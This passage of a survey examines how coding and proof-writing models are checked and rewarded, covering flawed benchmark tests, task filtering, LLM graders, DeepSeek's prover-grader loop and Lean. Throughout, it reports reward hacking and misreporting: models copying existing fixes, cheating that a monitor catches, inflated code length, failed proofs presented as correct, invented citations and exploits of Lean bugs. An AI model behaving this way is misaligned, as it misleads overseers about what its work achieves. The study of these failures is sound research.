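The two groups' results differ mainly because they chose their samples differently. A test that rejects correct answers makes models fail, so a set of tasks that a strong model keeps failing will contain many faulty tests. If none of the other 362 tasks in the benchmark were flawed, OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the whole. The groups also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a valid solution, while METR counted tasks whose tests had rejected one. A model can also fail a flawed task because its patch is wrong. METR's sample is small, so its result is consistent with a true rate as high as about 19%.

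Unfair tests can reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word. A student trained on such a task is rewarded for recalling or guessing the hidden requirement, and gets no reward for an equally good patch that doesn't meet it.

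OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a benchmark whose answers have leaked can make rival models look better. But OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check, and five months later it also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

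The withdrawal followed an audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and the leading models' pass rate on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, with five engineers reviewing each one, 249 (34.1% of the 731) were identified as broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

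Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers identified these inadequate tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for only 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low, because trying to get a wrong patch past a test suite reveals more gaps than reading it does. When Yu and colleagues tried deliberately wrong patches against the tests of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, systems' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. The result also shows that harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests.

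### Removing bad tasks before training

A developer who builds training tasks from real projects can expect to collect the same flaws. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba describes how it trains coding models despite them. The team judges a checker by three qualities:

- *Scalability*: whether the checker can produce verdicts cheaply enough for training.
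- *Faithfulness*: how much of what the user wanted the verdict reflects.
- *Robustness*: whether the verdict stays reliable on unusual answers and when a model is training against it.

The team thinks most checkers have only two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Language model judges are scalable and can take more into account, but a student can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

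The team's software takes a merged change from a public project, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the old code. It keeps a test suite only if the suite fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. This shows that the tests run and detect the bug, but not that they match the description. The team therefore added an AI agent that explores the project, reads the tests and decides whether the description is clear and whether the tests check what it asks for. With examples and the original fix to consult, the agent scored 91 on clarity and 81 on the match between description and tests, where 100 is perfect agreement with human judgments.

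Bad tasks were much more common among the tasks a model never solved than among those it solved often. After removing bad tasks, the team trained a model by reinforcement learning. It scored better on SWE-bench Pro and on a version of SWE-bench in several programming languages, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Xiaomi tested more directly, in *CodeMidas*, whether such filtering is worth the lost data. They built tasks from existing programs without using bug reports. Their software removes a working feature from a project, describes what the feature did, and has a model write it again. It gets the expected results by running the original code, and it removes any test that checks for something missing from the description. A test suite must then fail twice on the project without the feature and pass four times with the original code.

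Three more filters use AI models' attempts at the tasks. One model looks for leftover files that give the answer away. Another reviews four attempted solutions to each task for false acceptances and false rejections, and the researchers drop tasks with defective tests. Finally, they drop any task that a leading model always solves or always fails, which leaves 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages.

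Training on these tasks improved Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 on all five outside benchmarks, without a teacher model to copy. Its pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, which tests software repairs, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. On ProgramBench, the share of programs it rebuilt almost completely rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. The model also learned to read more of a project before changing anything.

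Training on a random 3,000 of the filtered tasks gave a score of 19.1% on DeepSWE, compared with 17.1% for about 8,000 tasks that had skipped the cleaning and filtering. Using all 5,545 filtered tasks gave 21.7%. The comparison doesn't show which filter helped most, because the 8,000 tasks skipped several at once. Still, a developer may get better results by filtering this heavily, even if it removes more than half of the tasks.

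The filter that drops unsolved tasks removes the problems from which a student trying to overtake its teacher has most to gain, those that the best available model cannot solve. Ye and colleagues remove unsolved tasks because they cannot tell whether the task is hard or the tests are broken, and both OpenAI and the Qwen team found that faulty tests are especially common among such tasks. Keeping them would require someone to check that the tests are fair, as OpenAI's engineers did for 138 tasks with at least six reviews each.

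### Training when the student can cheat

A model can pass sound tests dishonestly, for example by finding the existing fix instead of working one out. The Qwen team removed obvious routes to the answer before training, and most known shortcuts then had below-average pass rates. But looking up the solution, which occurred in only 4.3% of attempts, had a pass rate of 72.3%, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so training would reinforce it.

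The team therefore had a monitor check how the model reached each answer, including the commands it ran and the files it opened, and lower the reward for steps that looked like cheating. During training, an AI reviewer regularly read a sample of new attempts to find tricks the monitor did not yet recognise, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor. The table gives the results averaged over three versions of SWE-bench.

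| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without detected cheating | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with detected cheating | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor had a pass rate about eight points higher, so someone looking only at the tests would have preferred it. But its honest passes had dropped sharply late in training, while its overall pass rate could stay high.

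The 0.56% covers only the cheating that the monitor recognises. The team used the monitor both to train the model and to score it, so a student that learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed would look honest. Adding new patterns during training reduces this risk, but an independent reviewer reading the final model's attempts would be a stronger test. The 60.53% also includes any patches that passed honestly but were still wrong, and other studies suggest these may be a substantial share. Even so, a 20-point rise in honest passes is large, and all three benchmarks showed gains, ranging from 15.6 to 28.5 points.

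### Checkers for work that tests do not cover

The Qwen team uses tests for bug fixes and three other kinds of checker for work that is harder to test. For web pages, it began with a model that judged each page's code and screenshots against a checklist. Students trained on the judge's scores learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without improving the pages as much. The team then built a checker that opens the page in a browser, clicks and types as a visitor would, and has a model judge recordings of the session. Students trained with it scored higher on new tasks, and their answers stayed about the same length.

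For everyday programming work, the team used the reactions of its own users, who were senior engineers at the company. A language model labelled the user replies in 125,528 of their sessions with a coding assistant as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding the first message of each session, 20.0% of replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. Training then made the assistant's approved behaviour more likely and its criticised behaviour less likely. The resulting model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained only to copy the same sessions, and 28.1% compared with 14.8% on an internal benchmark. Removing the criticised parts before copying made the model worse, probably because much of what they contained was still useful.

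The final kind of checker is an AI agent that grades whole programs a model has written from a description. It turns the description into a checklist, runs the program and gives it a score. To test the scores, the team gave the agent up to four programs for the same task and compared the one it scored highest with the one that did best on the original project's tests. With the best version of the agent's instructions, the two matched 67.4% of the time. Earlier versions had led the agent to grade programs without running them, repair bugs before grading, or make excuses for failures. Even more detailed instructions than the best version made the agent less accurate.

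Using that grading agent to filter the teacher's answers did little for the student. The team had a strong model write programs, then trained a smaller model on them. The student scored 11.4 before training. Training on 9,139 programs that the agent had rated highly raised the score to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random and 24.8 for all 19,050. The strong model was also the grading agent, so apart from the results of running the code, its verdicts added little information that the teacher didn't already have.

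### Must the checker improve along with the student?

The Qwen team concludes from these experiences that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model grows more capable, so developers must keep improving the checker along with the model. The team argues that every checker covers only part of what users want, because users cannot state all of it in advance. It adds that a model trained on the checker's verdicts tends to find and widen the gap between what the checker rewards and what users want. A checker adjusted to weak models may also stop separating good answers from bad ones once every answer looks competent, as Iyengar and Zhou and colleagues observed when stronger models wrote the answers.

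The monitoring experiment supports the claim, since the team had to find and add new tricks while the model was training. But the evidence comes from one developer working with its own models, and no run kept the monitor fixed after the start. Zhang's leaky tests caused no growing problem over 800 steps of training, so a fixed checker can last for a while when its errors are specific to single tasks. The team also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do. This rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but a developer can still write good tests for a particular one.

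The claim is more persuasive as practical advice, but it leaves open who improves the checker. If a stronger model improves it, that model's judgment may limit the student, though less so when the model writes tests whose results come from running code. Yu and colleagues used a model to write such tests, at about $5 for each task they strengthened. But they relied on the developers' correct fix to tell right patches from wrong ones, and no such fix exists for a problem that nobody has solved.

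### What a student can surpass its teacher in

A student trained by reinforcement learning can clearly overtake its teacher at passing tests. MiMo-V2.5's gains on tests it had not trained on suggest that the skill carries over to new projects. But in the published work discussed here, nobody asked maintainers to compare a student's patches with its teacher's, so it is less clear whether a student that passes more tests also writes more usable code.

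Suppose a teacher passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would accept 20 of those 50 patches. Its student passes 60. If maintainers would accept the same 40% of the student's passing patches, the student has 24 acceptable patches and has overtaken its teacher on that measure too. If they would accept less than a third, it has fewer than 20 and is behind its teacher despite its higher test score. That could happen if the extra passes come from incomplete fixes or from habits such as hiding errors.

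The student depends on the teacher or on people to learn the qualities that tests leave out. By copying the teacher, it can learn to follow a project's conventions, keep changes small and guess what the writer of a vague bug report wants. But copying only moves it towards the teacher's level on these skills, and later training on tests doesn't reward it for keeping them. To surpass the teacher on them, it needs judgments from people, such as maintainers' reviews or users' complaints, which are slow to collect. The Qwen team could gather more than 100,000 sessions because engineers at its company already used its assistant every day. A developer without such users cannot gather data this way.

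## Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

A machine can run a test suite on any program, though the tests miss some of what the program does. A written proof can't be run, so a person or a model has to read it and judge whether each step follows from the earlier ones. One bad step can invalidate the whole proof.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

Suppose a model is asked for the largest possible product of two nonnegative numbers that add up to 10. It might answer that the problem treats the two numbers alike, so the best choice must make them equal, which gives 5 × 5 = 25.

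The answer is right and the argument is plausible, but it has a gap. A problem can treat two numbers alike and still have its best solution where they differ. If the goal were to maximize the sum of the two squares, the same argument would give 5² + 5² = 50, but 10 and 0 give 100. A sound proof uses 5 + d and 5 − d for the two numbers, so their product is 25 − d², which cannot exceed 25.

A program that only compares the final number with a key passes a faulty argument that reaches the right answer, so reinforcement learning would reward it as much as a sound one. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often models reach the right answer without a valid proof. They took competition problems with final answers, kept the solutions that reached the right one, and had expert judges read the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores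 on final answers alone. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%.

Models also give little warning when a proof has failed. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, yet the models almost always presented their solutions as correct. One model correctly worked out that every even number solved a problem, then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that checks for a single boxed answer. Newer models write much better proofs, but in the later Open Proof Corpus, models still acknowledged failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions. o3 wrote 109 of those 114.

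### Expert readers and marking schemes

Expert readers set the standard for written proofs, though they make mistakes too. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. In four weeks the judges labelled 5,062 proofs as right or wrong, about 20 per judge per working day. Two judges graded the same proof in about 10% of cases and agreed 90.4% of the time.

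If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 5%. Most disagreements came from a flaw that one judge had overlooked. The true error rate is probably higher than 5%, because a subtle flaw that fools one reader is more likely to fool another, and two fooled readers count as agreeing.

Judges also need a rule for how much a proof may leave out. The Open Proof Corpus judges followed written guidelines on acceptable omissions, which the researchers refined after a pilot on about 300 proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7 points. Its guideline gives 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for the rest, but experts may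 also give scores in between.

Some proof problems allow a partial check that takes less expert time. *IMProofBench* (2025) pairs each of its 77 research-level proof problems with smaller questions that have final answers, so a program can mark those while experts read the proof. Correct answers to the smaller questions do not establish that the proof is correct, though a wrong answer is a reason to doubt it.

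### Models as graders

Language models can grade proofs at low cost, but early ones were far too generous. Petrov and colleagues had three models grade solutions using the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. Experts had given QwQ's solutions an average of 1.2 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 23.8. The graders inflated some models' totals as much as 22-fold. OpenAI's o4-mini came much closer to the experts' marks, but it gave solutions by OpenAI's own models 41.3% more points than those marks would justify. A student model trained against that grader could gain reward by writing like an OpenAI model.

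Later graders did better. Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on grading 292 proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 matched the experts' verdict on 89.3% of the proofs, close to the rate at which two experts agreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on 85.4% and o3 on 83.1%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, matched it on 61.4%, less than the 64% that a grader would get by rejecting every proof.

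An accuracy of 89.3% is still poor for a checker on hard problems. GPT-5 misjudged 10.7% of the proofs, and 64% of the proofs were wrong, so it could have accepted up to 16.7% of the wrong ones. If it erred equally often on right and wrong proofs, then on a problem where 2% of attempts are right, only about 15% of the proofs it accepted would be right. That share would be 28% for a single human judge with a 5% error rate, and 88% if two such judges, erring independently, both had to accept the proof.

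Luong and colleagues set a harder test with 1,000 proofs that experts had graded, split about evenly among four grades from correct to incorrect. Models had to choose the grade from only the problem and the proof. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 44.3% of the time. Guessing would give about 25%.

The same paper also reports a much more favourable result. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a reference solution and marking guidelines, its average scores for 14 public models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. On 170 of Google DeepMind's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. Each average covers 30 problems, so mistakes on single proofs largely cancel out. Such a grader can rank models well, but its mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning, which rewards each proof separately. Luong and colleagues found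 that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct proofs that used an unusual approach.

A reference solution may help graders less than one would expect. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight graders the official solutions, the changes in accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +4.7 points, too little to establish any effect.

Whose proof the model is grading seems to matter more. In the same study, three of the four models that both wrote and judged proofs were least accurate when judging their own. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 84.8% to 87.8% of the other three models' proofs. A developer who uses one model as both student and grader should therefore expect it to make more grading mistakes than it would on another model's proofs.

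### How DeepSeek trained a prover and its grader

DeepSeek tried to build a grader good enough to train a prover against. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a training loop in which a prover writes proofs and a grader marks them. The loop uses no reference solutions or final answers.

The team first trained the grader. It collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the grader's reward is

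1 − |s′ − s|.

A grader that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert marked 0 therefore earns 0.5.

Under this reward, a grader can give a bad proof the correct score of 0, report a flaw that doesn't exist, and still earn full reward. To prevent this, experts also scored the grader's written reviews, and the team trained a second grader on those scores to check whether each reported flaw exists and justifies the score. The first grader's reward is multiplied by the second grader's verdict, so an invented flaw can reduce it to zero. The average quality of reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader measured that quality, and the first was trained to get high marks from it, so the real improvement may be smaller.

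The prover comes next. It writes a proof and then a review of its own proof, with a score. Its reward is

0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-review),

where the second term is high only if the prover's score for itself matches the grader's and the flaws it reports are real. The table works out some cases.

| Proof | Grader's score | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
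|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors, which the prover reports | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors, which the prover does not report | 0.5 | 1 | At most 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw, which the prover reports | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, which the prover does not report | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal flaw that the grader misses | 1 | 1 | Up to 1.00 |

The prover earns more by admitting a flaw than by hiding it, and more still by fixing it before finishing. This addresses the false claims of success that Petrov and colleagues saw, but only for flaws the grader can find. In the last row, a confident wrong proof earns as much as a correct one.

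As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the grader needs new examples. The team also automated the labeling of these examples. For each new proof, the grader writes several independent reviews, and the second grader votes several times on each review that reports a flaw. If the votes uphold enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If they uphold none of the reported flaws, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown away. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced expert labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

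### What stops the prover and grader from agreeing on errors

Several features of the loop work against it. The grader is rewarded for matching labels, not for approving the prover's work, so being lenient doesn't increase its reward. The first labels came from people. Repeated reviews also catch flaws that a single review would usually miss. If one review has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw, 64 independent reviews have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. The second grader then only has to confirm a flaw that a review has already pointed out, which is usually easier than finding it. A commenter in the LessWrong debate made the same point about security holes.

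But 64 reviews by one model are not independent. If the model cannot detect a certain kind of flaw, no number of reviews will reveal it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes, and repeated reviews by one model may be even less independent. The prover in DeepSeek's loop also starts each round as a copy of the grader, so the two probably miss many of the same flaws.

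Once experts are no longer involved, the loop can make a blind spot worse. If every review misses a flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next grader learns from that label to accept the flaw. Two rounds without experts may be too few for this to do much damage, and the published results show no sign that it did.

### The scores that experts gave

The team got its best results by also using the grader after training. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using their reviews, stopping when one proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. A hard problem can take hundreds of thousands of reviews.

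Experts then marked the top-scoring proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems in the 2025 IMO, four of the six in the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of the 12 in the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. On Luong and colleagues' easier proof problems, it scored higher than the Gemini system that had reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, which got 89.0%. On the harder ones, it came close to that system's 65.7%. Each company hired its own experts to do the marking, so small differences between the two systems mean little.

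The grader's verdicts were also largely correct. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 reviews, and for the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. But the three contests have only 24 problems, and the model fully solved all but four. Four failures are too few to establish a low false acceptance rate.

Shao and colleagues' model also outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 contest-style problems, with one attempt per proof, but this evidence is weaker because their own grader scored the proofs. The prover had trained against earlier versions of that grader and the other models had not, so its lead may partly reflect how well it had learned to write proofs that the grader scores highly.

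### Checking research-level proofs

Unlike contest problems, research problems don't have short solutions that many people know how to judge. *First Proof* (2026) posted ten unpublished research questions in February with encrypted answers, but nobody formally graded the attempts. For the next ten questions, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the AI systems themselves and had experts referee the results (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems that call publicly available models many times.

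The four systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty specialists refereed them at a meeting on June 4–5, with two or three referees for each solution, and the editors settled the verdicts by June 8. If all thirty worked both days, checking took about 1.5 expert-days per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote nine of its ten solutions in 5.8 hours, and all ten cost $117.

The referees rated five solutions essentially flawless, 12 as needing minor revisions and three as needing major revisions. They rejected 19, though several of those were openly presented as partial. The editors told referees to count revisions as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician's correction without rereading it.

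The rejected proofs often failed at the hardest step. The referees found that the systems wrote out routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the difficult ones, calling them standard or citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Some of these gaps were easy for a specialist to spot:

- In a problem by the mathematician Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from one of his earlier papers and deduced the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved.
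- In a problem about random processes, the same model cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that exceptions are possible. The rest of the proof depended on those exceptions. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.
- In a problem on matroids, which are abstract models of independence, it spent a long time on easy material and then covered the crucial step with one vague paragraph and several irrelevant citations.

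A grader that judges a proof by how many of its steps are sound would score all three highly. DeepSeek's marking scheme would catch the first, because it gives no credit for a cited result unless the proof also proves it. That rule suits contests, but it would fail much good research. For example, all three referees rated one system's solution to the random-processes problem essentially flawless, and it relied on a published lemma by another mathematician. A grader for research proofs therefore has to open the cited paper and check that it contains the result.

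The flawless solution also took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees. As a grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes marked down unfamiliar arguments of this kind. The academic system that produced the solution passed on six of its nine problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it mainly called, passed on five of ten. The academic system did at least as well on every problem they both attempted, but cost 27 times as much.

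### Can a student pass the teacher that trained its grader?

Suppose a developer has a teacher mark thousands of proofs, trains a grader on those marks, and then trains a student against the grader. Every judgment in training comes from the teacher, yet the student may still overtake it at writing proofs, because a model can often recognise a good proof that it writes only occasionally. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs of each problem and pick one. Its single attempts were right 26% of the time. Its picks were right 36% of the time when it scored each proof separately and chose a top scorer, and 47% when it compared proofs in pairs. A student whose first attempts were as good as the proofs o4-mini picked would be well ahead of o4-mini's own first attempts.

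Flaws that the teacher misses limit this gain. When o4-mini scored proofs separately, attempts beyond the fifth brought no improvement, much as Dorner and colleagues' ceiling on repeated sampling would predict. With paired comparisons, results were still improving at eight attempts, so how a developer asks for the teacher's judgment matters as well as how good that judgment is. But no way of asking will reveal a flaw that the teacher cannot detect, and training on its verdicts gives a student no incentive to avoid such flaws.

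Expert labels can correct some of those blind spots. Dekoninck and colleagues took an 8B model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and used reinforcement learning to train it to match the experts' verdicts in their corpus. The share of test proofs it judged correctly rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, against 80.9% for R1, its teacher. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised its score to 88.1%, against 82.6% for R1. With 292 test proofs, each figure is uncertain by about four points either way, so the lead over R1 is suggestive but not firm. The model's gain over its own starting point is much larger. The test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs, which probably raised the model's score, and on other data the gain was smaller.

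DeepSeek's loop also depended on expert labels at the start, and Shao and colleagues report no run without them. Its contest results show that a prover can far surpass its starting model when a trained grader supplies the reward, but not how much it would have improved if another model had supplied the first labels.

*LeanPRM* (2026) describes graders trained on 10,634 written proofs in which the proof assistant Lean, rather than people, labelled the individual steps. They beat graders trained on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for steps of mathematical reasoning, on four of five benchmarks. Part of the advantage may come from training on proofs, and *LeanPRM* reports that this effect can't be separated from that of label quality. The human labels were also a weak baseline, since Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of them are wrong. All of the flawed proofs came from Anthropic's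 Claude models, so the graders may miss mistakes that Claude does not make.

Expert labels for research-level proofs will stay scarce. At the First Proof pace, 1,000 labels would take about six working years, so it matters which proofs the experts read. DeepSeek's labelling procedure sent them only the proofs on which automatic reviews were inconclusive. Proofs that passed every review went straight into the training data, although flaws the grader cannot detect would be found only among those proofs. Moya and colleagues' experiment with audits of accepted answers suggests that developers should also have experts read a random sample of the proofs that pass.

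## Proofs checked by machine

At First Proof, checking one research solution took about 1.5 days of a specialist's time. If a model writes its proof in a formal language instead of prose, a computer can check every step, and confident wording can't lead it to accept a gap. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

### How Lean confirms a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Take the claim that two numbers adding up to 10 have a product of at most 25. In Lean it reads:

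`example (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 10) : a * b ≤ 25`

The parentheses hold the assumptions. Here *a* and *b* are real numbers, and *h* is a label for the fact that they add up to 10. The goal comes after the last colon.

A user proves the goal by applying tactics, which are small programs that simplify, split or finish it. One tactic can replace *b* with 10 − *a*, which leaves the goal a(10 − a) ≤ 25. Another can use the fact that (a − 5)² is never negative. Expanding the square gives a² − 10a + 25 ≥ 0, which rearranges to the goal and completes the proof. The faulty argument that the two numbers must be equal "by symmetry" would fail because Lean has no valid step from symmetry to equality.

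Tactics may contain bugs, so Lean checks what they produce. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that tactics build a "proof term", a data structure that holds the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A small program called the kernel then checks that term. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel should reject any wrong proof the tactic produces. New proofs can cite Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already checked.

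### A valid proof about nothing

The kernel guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it does not check that the assumptions make sense. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean.

The problem concerns an endless repeating sequence of the letters a and b. Its shortest period is N, which is larger than 2ⁿ for some positive whole number n. The task is to prove that at least n finite words have a certain property. To say that N is the shortest period, the Lean version assumed that N is a period and that no natural number smaller than N is one. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and a proof can use this:

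1. N is larger than 2ⁿ, so 0 is smaller than N.
2. By assumption, 0 is therefore not a period.
3. Shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period.
4. The assumptions contradict each other, and a contradiction implies every statement.

The last step is ordinary logic. Suppose a claim A is both true and false. Then "A or X" is true for any X because A is true, and since A is also false, X must be true. The same few lines would prove the original problem or that 2 + 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem applies to no sequence because none satisfies its assumptions. CombiBench has since corrected the statement to rule out only periods between 0 and N, excluding 0.

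Faults in the software around the kernel can also let a model earn credit it doesn't deserve. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem could leave a hidden gap in a proof. If the proof also triggered a certain kind of error, Lean dropped the theorem without warning before the kernel checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such cases among the proofs DeepSeek had claimed for its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

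A prover can also cheat by citing an axiom added to the problem file, because Lean accepts axioms without proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a checking tool that allows only a conservative list of axioms.

Gupta and Joshi mention a review that describes training on checked answers as nearly immune to reward hacking, partly because a model cannot trick a proof checker. This is reasonable for the checker's kernel, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever the whole set-up reports as a success.

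### Training a prover without a teacher

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described by Hubert and colleagues, first learned by imitating people. Its 3B model trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Mathlib proofs. After that, it learned from its own attempts.

Given a statement to prove, the model suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, which returns either an error or a new goal, and the model then suggests tactics for the new goal. When the search finds a proof that Lean confirms, the model trains on it. This makes the model more likely to suggest the proof's tactics in similar situations and improves its estimates, so it guides the next search better.

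The model loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest part counts. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into two parts that need three and five more tactics. The score is −6, whereas adding the parts together would give −9. Splitting the same work into two parts of four tactics each would score −5, so the model learns to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

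This loop doesn't need anyone to supply proofs, but it does need statements to prove, and people had written far too few in Lean. The team therefore used a language model to translate about 1 million problems from prose into about 80 million Lean statements, a process called autoformalization.

The translations did not have to be faithful, because AlphaProof tried to either prove or disprove each statement. In one mistranslation that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe, the original problem gives P = t² − 12t + 180 and asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, P equals 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the Lean version used natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, so 4 − 24 is 0 and P is 180. The statement that P equals 160 exactly on day 2 is therefore false. No model can prove it, so it is useless as a test question, but in AlphaProof's loop a disproof of it would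 be correct reasoning and would count as a success like any other.

The translating model therefore influences which problems AlphaProof practises on, but not which proofs earn a reward. Poor translations can still waste practice. For example, a model that practises on statements with contradictory assumptions mainly learns to look for contradictions.

The main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of a set of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps each, a level earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reinforcement learning made small models more reliable but did not widen the range of problems they could solve. AlphaProof trained on far more problems and for much longer, and its search can combine steps that the model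 would rarely produce together in one attempt. The published results do not show which of these differences matters most.

For problems that were still too hard, the team had a model write many variants, such as simplified or more general versions, and ran the same training loop on them. The model being trained can then learn from solving easier variants, even if it never solves the original problem.

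### Scores and compute

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems in Lean: miniF2F, mostly from school competitions; past IMO problems other than geometry; and part of PutnamBench, from the Putnam contest. The table compares it with two open provers from 2025, Kimina-Prover Preview and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Prover | Compute per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | PutnamBench |
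|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | – | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | – | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, trained on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof, trained on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The miniF2F scores are not strictly comparable, because AlphaProof was tested on a corrected version of the benchmark and the others may not have been. The PutnamBench gap is much too large to have come from a few faulty statements. The compute figures leave out the main training phase.

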